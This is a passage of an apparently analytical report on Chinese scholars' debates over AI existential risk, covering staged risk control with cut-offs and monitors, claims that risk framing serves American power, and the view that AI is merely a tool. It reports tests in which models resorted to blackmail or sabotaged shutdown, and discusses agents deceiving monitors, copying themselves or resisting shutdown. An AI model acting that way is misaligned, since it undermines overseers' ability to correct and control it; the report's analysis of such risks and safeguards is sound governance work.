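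The argument also needs the premise that not developing AI is dangerous too. At a Shanghai conference in May 2025, Yao warned that countries had only a few years to prevent a permanent divergence in AI development, according to Fudan University's *Prof. YAO Xu on Global AI Dynamics and China's Strategic Position* (2025). A country that fell behind would depend on others' systems and have little influence over the rules for them. Calls for restraint may also be ineffective. Another Fudan report, *放心与放大* (2026) ("Reassurance and Amplification"), observes that three years of calls for stricter regulation have had no obvious effect and that competition between models has become fiercer.

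Chen Yun, a Fudan scholar of comparative politics, reaches a similar conclusion from social theory. *AI时代的数智治理* ("Digital and Intelligent Governance in the AI Era"), which Chen revised in March 2026, starts from Max Weber's distinction between judging whether a goal is right (value rationality) and working out how to reach it efficiently (instrumental rationality). Chen thinks AI's possibilities and risks are equally large, and wants people to get past both technological utopias and stories of doom. The distinction is useful here because "development" can mean either more computing power or better lives, and only better lives are obviously worth some risk.

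These scholars write of "balance", but none says how much economic growth would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Yao and colleagues concede that nobody can verify afterwards whether a government struck the balance correctly.

These scholars would draw red lines around a small class of intolerable risks, including systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems, misjudgement by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids, financial networks and space systems. On issues such as jobs and privacy, they would keep the rules flexible and let countries differ. This is better than simply balancing every risk, because some dangers can no longer be traded off. They propose to enforce the red lines by tracing violations to their source and holding someone responsible. That might deter a government or a company, but not a system that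 had already escaped their control.

Governments also have trouble keeping up. Xue gave several reasons at the China Development Forum in March 2024, according to the China Development Research Foundation's (2024) summary of the seminar. One is that technology moves faster than rules, a gap he later described to Sanders. Another is a lack of information. Companies don't know what officials worry about most, officials don't know what the technology might do, and sometimes both are equally uninformed. A third is that guarding against the misuse of AI is much more expensive than misusing it. According to the summary, Xue said that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might cause. He more likely meant that defenders have to spend much more than attackers, since the literal claim would be an argument against prevention.

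Liang Zheng, Xue's deputy at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, also thinks governance has fallen behind. In *中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* ("China Is Shaping AI Governance Mechanisms", 2025), Liang attributes this to models becoming more autonomous as well as more capable, and proposes a more adaptable framework for governing them. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raised a similar worry before ChatGPT. In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020), Wang warned that existing methods would struggle to contain the risks of a future "strong AI", because ethical constraints and corporate self-regulation could both fail. Wang called for a new academic field devoted to AI risk, a typical response on this side of the debate.

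### Weng Chunlu's AI "Chernobyl"

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, turns the general position into a long list of measures. In *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (2025), published in the journal *China Soft Science*, he asks how a society could avoid an AI "Chernobyl accident". He draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that modernisation produces dangers that can block its own progress, and takes the 1986 explosion at the Soviet nuclear power station as the obvious example. His comparison is with a civilian accident, not with the Cold War rivalry that Su Ruolin and Jia Kai warn against using as a model for AI in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy", 2025).

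Chernobyl is a good comparison for an AI catastrophe because the operators lost control of a complicated machine and the harm crossed borders and lasted for decades. But it compares poorly with extinction, because the plant's other reactors kept producing electricity, the last until 2000, and engineers elsewhere learned from the accident. Reactors also don't deceive their operators about their condition, as some AI models have in tests.

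Weng begins with what he regards as the ordinary method of controlling risk, which has two stages, "process" and "result". In the process stage, the authorities watch a danger develop and decide whether to act, and they may act before they are certain of harm. In the result stage, they choose measures to fit the harm they expect. In a sudden emergency, they usually first use forceful measures to restore order and later turn to repairing the damage those measures did to people's rights.

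He faults this approach for paying too little attention to whoever or whatever creates the danger, and for stopping at the harm when the harm may cause further problems. His own model therefore has four stages: agent, process, result, and then process again. At the first stage, regulators study what is peculiar about AI, which reaches conclusions in ways people cannot follow and acts too fast for them to correct a mistake. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, so a sensor error becomes a physical movement before anyone can step in. At the last stage, regulators deal with the harm's effects on later generations.

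Three "baselines" connect the stages. Transparency links the agent to the process, so that people can see what an AI is doing and why. Prevention comes between the process and the harmful result. Blocking, a slightly misleading name, applies after the result and means keeping harm from passing to later generations. The emergency switch that cuts off a dangerous machine belongs to prevention.

### A power grid under the three baselines

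Weng takes his examples from cars, hospitals, factories and city management. A single hypothetical case shows more easily how his measures fit together. Suppose a regional electricity company uses an AI agent to match supply with demand, and the agent can start power stations, switch lines and disconnect customers.

Under the transparency baseline, independent auditors trace how the agent reaches its decisions, without the developer having to publish its source code. The screen in the control room shows each important action and the reason for it. For example, it might show that the agent is about to disconnect a line because a sensor reports overheating. An engineer who knows that the line is cool can press a button to report the mistake. The company also records the source of all data, so that investigators can distinguish a faulty sensor from faulty training data.

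These measures work well against honest errors but less well against an agent that gives false reasons for its actions. Weng partly anticipates this problem, since he wants monitors to scan the system's underlying decision logic as well as its output, but researchers can so far scan that logic only imperfectly.

The prevention baseline starts with safety limits that change with conditions. The company might let the agent switch lines freely on a mild night but require an engineer's approval during a storm. Weng would have the company adjust the limits based on the agent's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents, and compensate customers if tighter limits made the service worse. In the worst case, a physical cut-off that does not depend on the agent's software trips like a circuit breaker. A simple offline program then takes over and keeps the most basic services running, such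 as power to hospitals and water pumps. The developer must also provide at least three other, technically different ways of handling each serious failure, which a third party tests.

Some of the preventive measures reach beyond the company. Weng would classify any model that writes code on its own as high-risk and have it audited monthly. If an agent of the same type failed dangerously in another country, regulators could freeze the relevant functions everywhere until they finished testing the agent. An agent's developers would remain liable for extreme failures for life.

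Under the blocking baseline, the company has to keep people doing some of the work and help pay to retrain the workers the agent replaces. Before a new version goes into service, its developer pays towards repairing the harm the old version did. Weng also wants higher energy taxes on AI systems that waste electricity. Much of this has little to do with catastrophe, since an energy tax would not stop a runaway agent. Protecting human skills matters more, because cutting off the agent is a much better option if people still know how to run the grid without it.

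The advantage of this approach is that a company could adopt much of it now. An electricity company can install a breaker and a backup program without predicting when AGI will arrive. Both would also help against hackers and ordinary software faults, so an official who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could still approve them.

Other items on the list are not ready for use. No institution has the authority to freeze an AI system's functions worldwide. Weng also wants developers to build into the core of a system an ethics check that cannot be bypassed, but that depends on solving a problem that Zeng says nobody has solved. The physical cut-off protects only one grid from one agent. If the agent had already copied itself to computers in other countries, disconnecting it at home would protect the local electricity supply but leave the copies running.

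### If there is no warning

Like Xue's agile governance, managing a risk in stages depends on surviving the first failure. It also depends on noticing the danger as it grows, and a sudden loss of control might allow neither. The most direct Chinese version of this objection is *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report by Yang Qingfeng's group that Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published a month before Yao Xu's. The group identifies three assumptions behind the usual approach, all of which they expect superintelligence to break: that AI develops continuously, that regulators can sort it into levels, and that it remains a tool. They add that the European Union's AI Act, the best-known system of risk levels, is already behind schedule because the technical standards for high-risk systems are not ready.

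In *Reflections on the Continuity Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Yang compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. One of the cracks is the change from a tool to an agent that acts for itself. The image is helpful, but AI could become an agent without a sudden change in what it can do, and only a sudden change would take regulators by surprise. Yang and colleagues propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, under which software would detect an ethical conflict, suspend it and refer it to people for a decision. This remedy also depends on having time, because a machine that had escaped control would keep acting while people decided.

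Qi Haotian, an international-relations scholar at Peking University, classifies AI risks in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025) by how serious they are and how easily people can identify them. Technical faults are usually easy to identify, while complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are not. A system quietly moving out of human control would presumably be both serious and hard to identify, the worst combination for anyone relying on early warning. Qi also notes that countries that disagree about how serious a risk is differ in their precautions and their willingness to cooperate. Even a clear warning in Beijing might therefore produce no response in Washington, or the reverse.

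Computer scientists make a related argument about what testing can show. *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026) sorts safety questions into three levels. At the first, engineers can prove in advance that a system is safe. At the second, they can discover that it is unsafe only when it does something wrong, and a long run of good behaviour does not prove it safe. At the third, they may never discover the danger. The paper places no present AI risks at the third level, but it recommends a shift from proving safety beforehand to controlling systems while they run, with restricted permissions, isolation and an emergency stop. This supports Weng's preference for cut-offs and backups, but it also means that a perfect safety record on the power grid would not show that the agent was safe.

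Weng has a reply to the objection. He divides AI dangers into "grey rhinos", which people can see coming and ignore, and "black swans", which nobody foresees, and intends his measures for both. He says regulators should treat the worst case as certain to happen, not as a statistical rarity, and assume that a system will keep getting worse after it crosses the safety threshold. The cut-off and the offline backup would then be in place before any warning came.

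A breaker can help when nobody predicted a disaster, but only if something triggers it, and a deceptive system might give no sign until it was too late for the breaker to help. Yao and colleagues report tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios, and others in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. The testers caught this behaviour, which is some reassurance to people who favour managing the risk, but a more capable model might recognise a test and hide it.

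Yao and colleagues say regulators face a Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are obvious, society depends on it too much to change it easily. With AGI, governments might fail to notice that it had arrived and miss their chance to act, or they might wrongly think it had arrived and hold back useful technology. The Fudan team presents these as two sides of one problem. If Zeng is right about superintelligence, failing to notice is the much worse mistake, because a country can recover from regulating too early.

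Weng seems unsure that institutions will be enough. At the end of his article, he suggests that some people in critical fields should live entirely apart from AI so that it could never learn how they think. He takes the idea from the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's novel series *The Three-Body Problem*, who keep their plans secret from an alien enemy, and he admits that it sounds like science fiction. By adding this suggestion to his proposals for energy taxes and audit rules, he also concedes that the audits might fail.

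Xue comes closer to naming a point at which development should stop. In the interview translated by Pekingnology, he said that people must keep ultimate control of AI, and that the world must avoid a stage in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it would become. Regulators could watch for this, for example by asking laboratories how much of their research their own models do. But when TC260 reported a trend towards such self-improvement less than two months later, Xue had not said who should call a halt, or how early.

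## The case that existential risk is a frame that serves American power

Some Chinese scholars are more interested in who is describing the danger of AI than in what AI might do. They suspect that American talk of existential risk helps American companies and the US government, whether or not the risk is real. Dong Ting of Tsinghua's CISS made the fullest case for this view in a September 2025 China Daily article. Her version is fairly mild, because she is just as suspicious of European and Chinese definitions of the risk.

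### Dong Ting's argument

Dong begins with Geoffrey Hinton's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he warned again that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely, she writes. But at one conference after another, experts agree on the risks and sign declarations, and then their countries go back to competing. She says it puzzled her for years that even survival can't unite people, if the threat is truly existential.

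Governments usually handle a dangerous technology, she says, by identifying the risk and then designing rules for it. They can do this for nuclear weapons because blast, radiation and fallout are physical facts, and for climate change because it has measurable indicators and an increasingly solid scientific consensus. But she calls AI "a blank canvas". Nobody can convince everyone that its greatest risk is mass unemployment, discriminatory algorithms, a takeover by superintelligence, or something people have not yet heard of.

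Dong argues that because measurement cannot settle the question, interests settle it. She thinks people now design the governance they want first and then define the problem it is supposed to solve, reversing the usual order. They compete to have their own definition accepted as the scientific consensus. A definition of AGI, for example, would determine which models fall under rules written for AGI, and a list of unacceptable uses would determine which products a company can sell. In her view, such choices will shape the direction of the technology, the structure of international markets and even the world order.

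This is why she distrusts American talk of existential risk, which presents Silicon Valley as both a danger and a partner. If diplomats drafting an international agreement on AI think the main danger is a model that escapes control, they will want advice from people who have trained such models, many of whom work for a few American companies. If they think it is unemployment, they are more likely to invite labour ministries and trade unions.

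Dong finds the same habit among companies and professions. OpenAI stresses aligning AI with human goals, which is a real technical problem but also one of its research strengths. Anthropic promotes "constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow written principles, in areas where it claims special expertise. Other firms choose safety benchmarks on which they do well. Computer scientists warn of technical catastrophe, philosophers of moral hazards and economists of upheaval in the labour market, each demonstrating the need for their own profession.

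She does not deny the danger. She writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and that countries need technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards however they define the risk. She considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary, and would prefer "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different models of governance, learn from one another and keep one another in check.

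Her later work suggests how China and the United States might cooperate without agreeing on what AI's greatest risk is. In her chapter of the June 2026 report from Tsinghua CISS, she proposes that when a suspicious AI-generated video appears during a crisis, the two governments give each other a few hours to consult before either responds. She also proposes that they make their technical labels for synthetic images readable in both countries.

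Dong is persuasive about why definitions matter, but less so about why cooperation fails. Countries often compete even when they agree about a danger. The United States and the Soviet Union knew what a hydrogen bomb would do and still built thousands of them, and countries still argue about who should cut emissions after decades of climate measurements. Their disagreements can also arise without manipulation, because countries perceive the seriousness of a risk differently, as Qi Haotian notes.

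A reader who applies her test to her own remedy would find a Chinese interest behind it, because a world of competing governance models suits a country that does not want to live under rules written in Washington or Brussels. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it may well work for chatbots or hiring software, where countries can compare results after a few years and copy the better rules. It is much riskier for a system that might escape control, because one country's failed experiment could harm all the others.

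### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of the existential-risk frame may be arguing that the danger is invented, that it is real but its promoters describe it in ways that suit them, or that the promoters are sincere but their warnings still help preserve an American lead. These claims need different evidence, and a scholar who makes one has not endorsed the others.

It is hard to find a Chinese policy scholar who says outright that the danger is invented. The nearest example is a January commentary in China Daily (2026) by a mathematician and economist who teaches part-time at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It says that "AI doomers" attribute "insidious agency" to programs that only do what their designers programmed them to do, and calls for attention to realistic risks instead of exaggerated fears.

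Chinese scholars do often describe a different American warning, that *China's* AI is a threat, as a fabrication. In Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), a commentary in a Party-owned tabloid, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says the United States is in a "state of panic" over Chinese AI. Lu Chuanying, an international-relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, makes a more specific accusation in People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026). The article cites the American journalist Taylor Lorenz, who reported that an organisation called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to promote American AI and disparage China's. Lu says such campaigns push Washington towards tougher sanctions and protect the market share of American firms. His complaint is about hostility to Chinese products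 and doesn't depend on the claim that AI might cause human extinction.

Dong is the clearest example of a scholar who accepts the danger but distrusts the way people describe it. Gao Qiqi, now at Fudan, is harsher about American motives. In *从独占幻想到全球共享* ("From the Fantasy of Exclusive Possession to Global Sharing"), written after ChatGPT's release, he argues that American elites dream of keeping AI's productive power to themselves, and that this is politicising technology and splitting the world in half. He is criticising the wish to monopolise AI rather than talk of extinction. He also co-wrote the *Science* paper on extreme AI risks, so he evidently sees no contradiction between suspecting American elites and worrying about the technology.

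The work of Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan, comes closest to the claim that sincere warnings can still protect an American lead, although she doesn't put it in those words. She explained her view of American policy in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an August interview with the Shanghai news and commentary site Guancha.cn.

### Cai Cuihong on what three administrations share

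Cai divides American policy into three stages. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei, and transactions. The Biden administration identified and controlled the technologies that determine how capable China's best models can become, including chip design software, manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI, and promised in its 2025 action plan to export the whole package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners.

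According to Cai, all three administrations assumed that China is the United States' most important strategic competitor in AI. She finds the same agreement throughout American politics. Republicans fear that early regulation will make the country lose to China, while Democrats fear that a lack of regulation will cause a public backlash that eventually damages American competitiveness. They therefore argue about how to compete and how much to sacrifice for it, and even people who want more safety rules defend them as a way to win.

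Her description of Anthropic shows how concern about safety can support this premise. She counts it among the firms that "place greater weight on frontier model safety". She says these firms value preserving the American advantage in advanced AI over short-term revenue, and so have publicly supported strict controls on chip exports. She does not accuse them of insincerity, but a company that believes both that frontier AI is very dangerous and that Americans should control it will favor the same measures in its safety policy and its China policy.

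Cai also reports that American startups fear only large companies will be able to afford model registration, safety evaluations and legal liability. The same worry would apply equally to foreign competitors. Safety rules could thus entrench the leading firms without anyone having planned it, since a firm with twenty employees can't afford a compliance department.

Her view of the dangers themselves is close to that of the scholars who want to manage them. She tells Guancha.cn that China and the United States could develop common methods for testing frontier models without revealing trade secrets. The tests would check whether a model makes biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and whether AI agents depart from human goals as they carry out tasks. Cai (2026), *Shared safety responsibility*, published the day before President Trump left Beijing in May, describes building guardrails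 as a global responsibility that the two countries share.

Her more theoretical article *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?") explains how she fits these views together. The "trap" is the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Cai argues that AI gives great powers more to fight over, including standards and the narratives through which people understand the technology, which is close to Dong's point. But she argues that AI also makes them depend on each other for security. She thinks shared risks are one reason China and the United States are unlikely to slide into simple confrontation, an argument that works only if the risks are real.

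### When everything becomes national security

The broader Chinese criticism of American policy is that it overextends national security, a practice called 泛安全化 (*fan anquanhua*). The criticism builds on the concept of *securitisation*. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) defines the securitisation of AI as presenting the technology as a security issue to justify exceptional political and regulatory treatment. The paper studies 25 speech acts about AI in the United States, so Chinese scholars are not alone in noticing the practice there.

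Ding Di of Tongji University writes in *美国对华关系安全化评析* ("An Assessment of the Securitisation of US Relations with China", 2023) that excessive securitisation makes an existing rivalry more zero-sum, while overextension spreads new security risks to the rest of the world. He argues that Washington has tied trade, scientific cooperation and cultural exchange to national security to mobilise support against China. The policy then becomes hard to abandon, even though the United States loses more as it invests more.

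Ding applied the idea to AI the following year in *大国竞争、战略稳定与治理合作* ("Major Power Competition, Strategic Stability and Governance Cooperation", 2024). He finds that from Obama to Biden, the American AI security agenda grew to cover public safety, competition with other great powers and military strategy. He accepts that Washington wanted to preserve strategic stability and leave some room for cooperation. But he thinks it put winning the competition and keeping technological hegemony first, and that international safety cooperation was an "accessory" (附属品) to those goals. He concludes that China needs a security agenda of its own that serves a wider public.

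Ye Hailin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues in *泛安全化背景下的国际信任缺失与重构* ("The Loss and Rebuilding of International Trust amid Overextended Security", 2024) that when governments see threats everywhere, they trust one another less and rely more on themselves, which frightens the others in turn. Ye is not writing about AI, but Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, makes a similar point about it. She told People's Daily Online that abuse of the concept of security has badly damaged trust and made it harder for countries to cooperate on security standards, data flows and risk assessment. In the same article, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, says some Americans overstretch the concept of national security to justify containing China and to rally allies.

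These critics still take AI's dangers seriously. Zhang lists "potential autonomous risks" among the problems that no state can handle alone, and Li includes the misuse of large models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS goes furthest, warning in the center's report that if officials treat every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, safety cooperation will become politically difficult just when countries need it most. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors, and he includes loss of control over advanced AI among their shared risks.

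Dong worries that talk of existential risk has become a tool of competition. Xiao has nearly the opposite worry, that talk of competition is pushing existential risk off the agenda. Both can happen, but someone who mainly shares Xiao's worry should want Americans to talk about existential risk more.

China is open to the same criticism, because its government has also stretched the meaning of security a long way by testing chatbots for loyalty to socialist values. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), the political scientist Zeng Jinghan argues that ChatGPT's success made the Chinese authorities anxious about ideological and regime security as well as about falling behind, and that they regulated generative AI to protect domestic stability.

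### Does the argument hold up?

The obvious objection to the sceptics is that having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. American AI companies may gain from a reputation for building dangerously powerful machines, but that is not evidence about how the machines will behave.

Chinese scientists with no obvious reason to help American companies have given the same warnings. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues trace concern about AI safety among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s, several years before ChatGPT. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo over the years and finds that they recognise both immediate and more distant dangers, though it calls some of their reasoning fuzzy. If existential risk were purely an American invention, these scientists would have had to adopt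 it against their country's interests.

A sceptic could answer that the Chinese warnings are not fully independent. Chinese and Western scientists read the same papers and sign the same statements, and international statements have helped give the subject standing in China. Western essays also reach a large Chinese audience. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland media sources on four American texts about superintelligence and found that 85% took no position for or against them. This may not show that Chinese readers accept such warnings as free of American propaganda, because many of the sources had removed the politics. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four texts. The financial news provider Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of an essay by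 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, which was the passage most likely to make readers suspicious of the warning.

The sceptics find some of their best evidence in original texts that make fear of the technology and the wish to stay ahead of China parts of a single argument. Amodei's essay soberly describes AI's risks and presents the Communist Party as a route to totalitarian rule, and he is a leading advocate of chip controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts superintelligence within a few years and argues for a government project to sustain American dominance.

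Elsewhere in American politics, some people treat the race with China as a reason to ignore existential risk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race through newspaper ads and industry papers. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay opposing safety regulation that the greatest single risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

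The order of events also counts against the strongest versions of the sceptics' case. By Cai's own account, Washington introduced its controls on advanced chips in 2022, before the public warnings about extinction in 2023, so it did not need those warnings to justify the controls. The competition also continued when official interest in AI's dangers declined. If talk of existential risk were essential to American power, Washington would have had good reason to keep it up. Instead, Lu and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The New Stage of US-China AI Rivalry under Trump 2.0"), describe the second Trump administration's policy as "de-ethicised" (去伦理化), with innovation first, minimal regulation and a more systematic use of sanctions. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo, in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power", 2026), cite other Chinese research that found American strategy becoming more confrontational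 while ideas about governance faded.

The sceptics' argument is stronger when they say that motives matter while evidence is thin. If the chance of an AI catastrophe could be measured directly, nobody would need to know who benefits from a warning about it. But nobody can measure it yet, experts disagree, and governments are already writing definitions and thresholds into rules that tend to outlast the uncertainty in which they were written. This is a good reason to have the warning checked by people who gain nothing from it, but not to set it aside.

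### Evidence that would separate the claims

Researchers with no stake in American companies, perhaps at a Chinese or Brazilian university, could test whether the danger is invented. They could repeat the experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown, using both Chinese and American models. If the behaviour disappeared after small changes to the test, the China Daily commentator would have a stronger case that people are reading intentions into ordinary software. If it persisted in models from several countries, the claim that Americans invented the danger would be very hard to defend. Sceptics could still reasonably say that deception in a test falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction.

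Self-interest is harder to detect because people's sincere beliefs often match their interests. Cai notes in Guancha.cn that Nvidia, which sells chips, wants to keep exporting all but the most advanced ones, while Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, supports strict controls. Neither position hurts the company's business much, so we can't tell from either whether the company is sincere. A better test would be whether a company supports rules that delay its own best model as readily as rules that hold back a competitor. Internal documents would also help if they showed executives privately dismissing the risks they describe in public, or worrying about them just as much.

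Whether the frame preserves an American lead is a question about results, not motives, and Cai's evidence partly counts against the claim that it does. She says that years of chip restrictions failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, citing Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose makers acknowledge that it still trails the best American systems. She also thinks Washington could exclude Chinese models without formally banning them, through procurement rules, security advisories and pressure on companies that use them.

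The joint testing she proposes would show what such measures were for. If a Chinese model passed safety tests that both countries had agreed on, and Washington still excluded it on safety grounds, the sceptics would have strong evidence that safety was not the real reason. If American regulators held back an American model that failed the tests, the sceptics would find it much harder to argue that the rules existed to protect an American lead.

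## The view that AI remains a tool, and the replies to it

Some Chinese writers think AI is a tool and will remain one, however clever it looks. They therefore reject the premise behind warnings about runaway AI, which is that a machine could act against the people who built it. Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, made this argument in a June 2026 essay, *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势* ("Seizing the Moment for AI Development by Clearing Away Misconceptions"). Yang is not a policy scholar, but his essay rests on Marxist theory and appeared in the Communist Party periodical *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿).

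### Yang Jianlei on AI as a means of production

Yang Jianlei describes a large model as a system for statistical modelling, with algorithms as its engine, computing power as its base and data as its raw material. He writes that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful "black box". The model compresses huge amounts of data, extracts regularities from them and uses these to predict what is likely in new situations. He thinks this is enough to explain why it can recognise patterns far better than people.

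He then turns to historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces things shapes its institutions and ideas. Marxists call the tools, machines and materials used in work the *means of production*. Together with workers and their skills, these make up a society's *productive forces*, and better tools show that those forces have advanced. Yang Jianlei considers AI a new tool of this kind. He also calls it *objectified labour*, meaning past human work stored in a thing. A loom contains the labour of the people who built it, and a language model contains the work of programmers, chipmakers and everyone whose writing went into its training.

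On this view, AI imitates intelligent behaviour but has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. Yang Jianlei blames ignorance of how the technology works for both the panic about machines replacing humans and the opposite belief that algorithms can solve everything. He warns that such confusion could very easily lead to "strategic misjudgement" (战略误判).

He doesn't say what the misjudgement would be, but the rest of the essay suggests that a government expecting a superhuman mind soon might spend its money on ever larger models, or be too frightened to use AI widely. He opposes "large-model worship" and wants China instead to build smaller, specialised models for its factories and hospitals, where its electricity supply and complete range of industries give it an advantage.

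The essay is less convincing about the fear that AI will replace humans, which can mean taking their jobs or taking their place on Earth. Yang Jianlei answers both versions by saying that AI's purpose is to free people from dull and dangerous work, but that purpose doesn't guarantee the result. He also writes that machines in industry have evolved from tools that passively carry out orders into "active collaborative agents" that perceive and decide, which is hard to reconcile with calling them ordinary tools. He evidently sees some danger, since he asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep the technology controllable.

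### Marxists who worry about the owners

A Marxist view of technology can also support more concern about AI. In a companion essay in the same issue, Wang Xiaowei quotes Marx's description of machines as organs of the human brain made by the human hand, but says Marx never treated technology as merely a way to raise efficiency. Marx also asked who owned the machines and what they did to workers. Wang Xiaowei wants society to control technology so that it does not become a means for capital to dominate people.

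Wang Xingfu, a Fudan University specialist in foreign Marxism, goes further in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era", 2025). Marx wrote that in every society one kind of production dominates the others, like an "ether" that determines the weight of everything within it. Wang Xingfu thinks AI is the ether of the present age. Even if AI has no mind, a tool with that much influence over social relations is very different from a simple tool such as a hammer.

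These writers are concerned about the people who control AI. In *从巨机器到超级智能* ("From Megamachine to Superintelligence", 2026), Gu Chao and Zhao Tianyu say the greatest worry about superintelligence is the power it could give a handful of technology monopolies. They want open-source audits, democratic governance and shared benefits, and propose replacing "AI ethics" with "AI politics". Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, makes a similar argument in *人工智能的隐晦政治* ("The Obscure Politics of AI", 2026), an article translated into Chinese. He calls uncontrollable AI a myth and says the real problem is that a few powerful people control the technology undemocratically.

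### Di Dongsheng on superintelligence and work

Di Dongsheng, an international-relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, also doubts that a superhuman mind is coming, but he expects ordinary AI to do great social damage. He makes both arguments in *China's AI Strategy* (2025), an essay that appeared in a Renmin publication and was translated by the newsletter Sinification.

Di compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to the Daoist search for immortality. He says Americans expect a general-purpose model to reach sudden enlightenment, after which it would equal or surpass the best experts in every field and improve itself ever faster. They hope such a model will win them the competition with China, and fear that China will build one first. He describes Chinese AI as a skilled craftsman who keeps getting better at particular trades, in mines, ports and hospitals.

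He suspects that the moment of enlightenment may never arrive, because AI's abilities might keep approaching it without reaching it. The dream of superintelligence would then do little except comfort American technology companies as Chinese competitors overtake them. He thinks the AI bubble might burst if investors came to agree.

Di offers no measurements to support this curve. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws suggests that AI can become dangerous well before it becomes godlike. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes in her introduction to the translation that Di seems less concerned about Xi Jinping's "no less messianic" belief in what AI can do. She adds that China may have a bubble too.

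Di expects that the jobs lost to robots will not be replaced, because robots will also build and repair the robots. When cars replaced carriages, by contrast, coachmen disappeared but many more people found work as drivers and mechanics. In his account, work would become a privilege, and most people would contribute to society by consuming things or giving one another emotional support.

He predicts a division between the people who control AI and the people it controls. The first group would live long, healthy lives, while the second would be poor, ignorant and sickly, and would live in an illusion designed for them. He proposes judging whether a country is really socialist by the size of the gap between the two groups.

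Marx expected that once there was plenty for everyone, society would distribute goods according to need. Di thinks Marx underestimated the darker side of human nature. He predicts "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), in which the groups that most alarm the rulers get the largest benefits. The phrase is a pun on the socialist principle of "distribution according to labour" (按劳分配).

Yang Jianlei and Di therefore agree that no digital mind is about to take over, but they disagree about most of AI's other effects. Yang Jianlei thinks AI will free workers for more creative jobs, while Di thinks few jobs will be left for them. If the division Di describes became permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe as philosophers use the term. It would ruin most people's prospects without killing them, and it could happen without conscious machines.

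### Yang Qingfeng's three breaks

Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who compares AI's development to a cracked rock, thinks the tool view assumes that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages in one continuous line of progress, each simply a better tool than the last. He denies that they form such a line in his 2025 article in *Social Sciences in China*.

He also says that people who call AI an assistant are often describing how it should be used, not what it is. This applies well to Yang Jianlei, who writes that people really want AI to be an extension of their abilities, not another mind. People may well want that, but their wishes don't determine what a laboratory will build.

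Yang Qingfeng identifies three breaks. The *technological* break is the change from a tool to an autonomous agent. The *philosophical* break comes when superintelligent systems become subjects of knowledge, meaning that they know things themselves rather than just helping people to know them. The *ontological* break is a change in the basic conditions of human existence.

His example of the technological break is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot. The company trained it on robot movements and on images and text from the internet. It could then handle unfamiliar objects and follow commands that were not in its robot training, such as picking up the smallest object. When it reasoned in steps, it could also choose a nearby object to use as a makeshift hammer, which an ordinary tool can't do.

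He adds a thought experiment about switching a machine off. People can throw away a broken appliance without owing it an explanation, but an agent might respond to a shutdown order by freezing in something like fear, copying itself elsewhere or trying to change its owners' minds. This is a useful way to tell a tool from an agent because it depends on observable behaviour.

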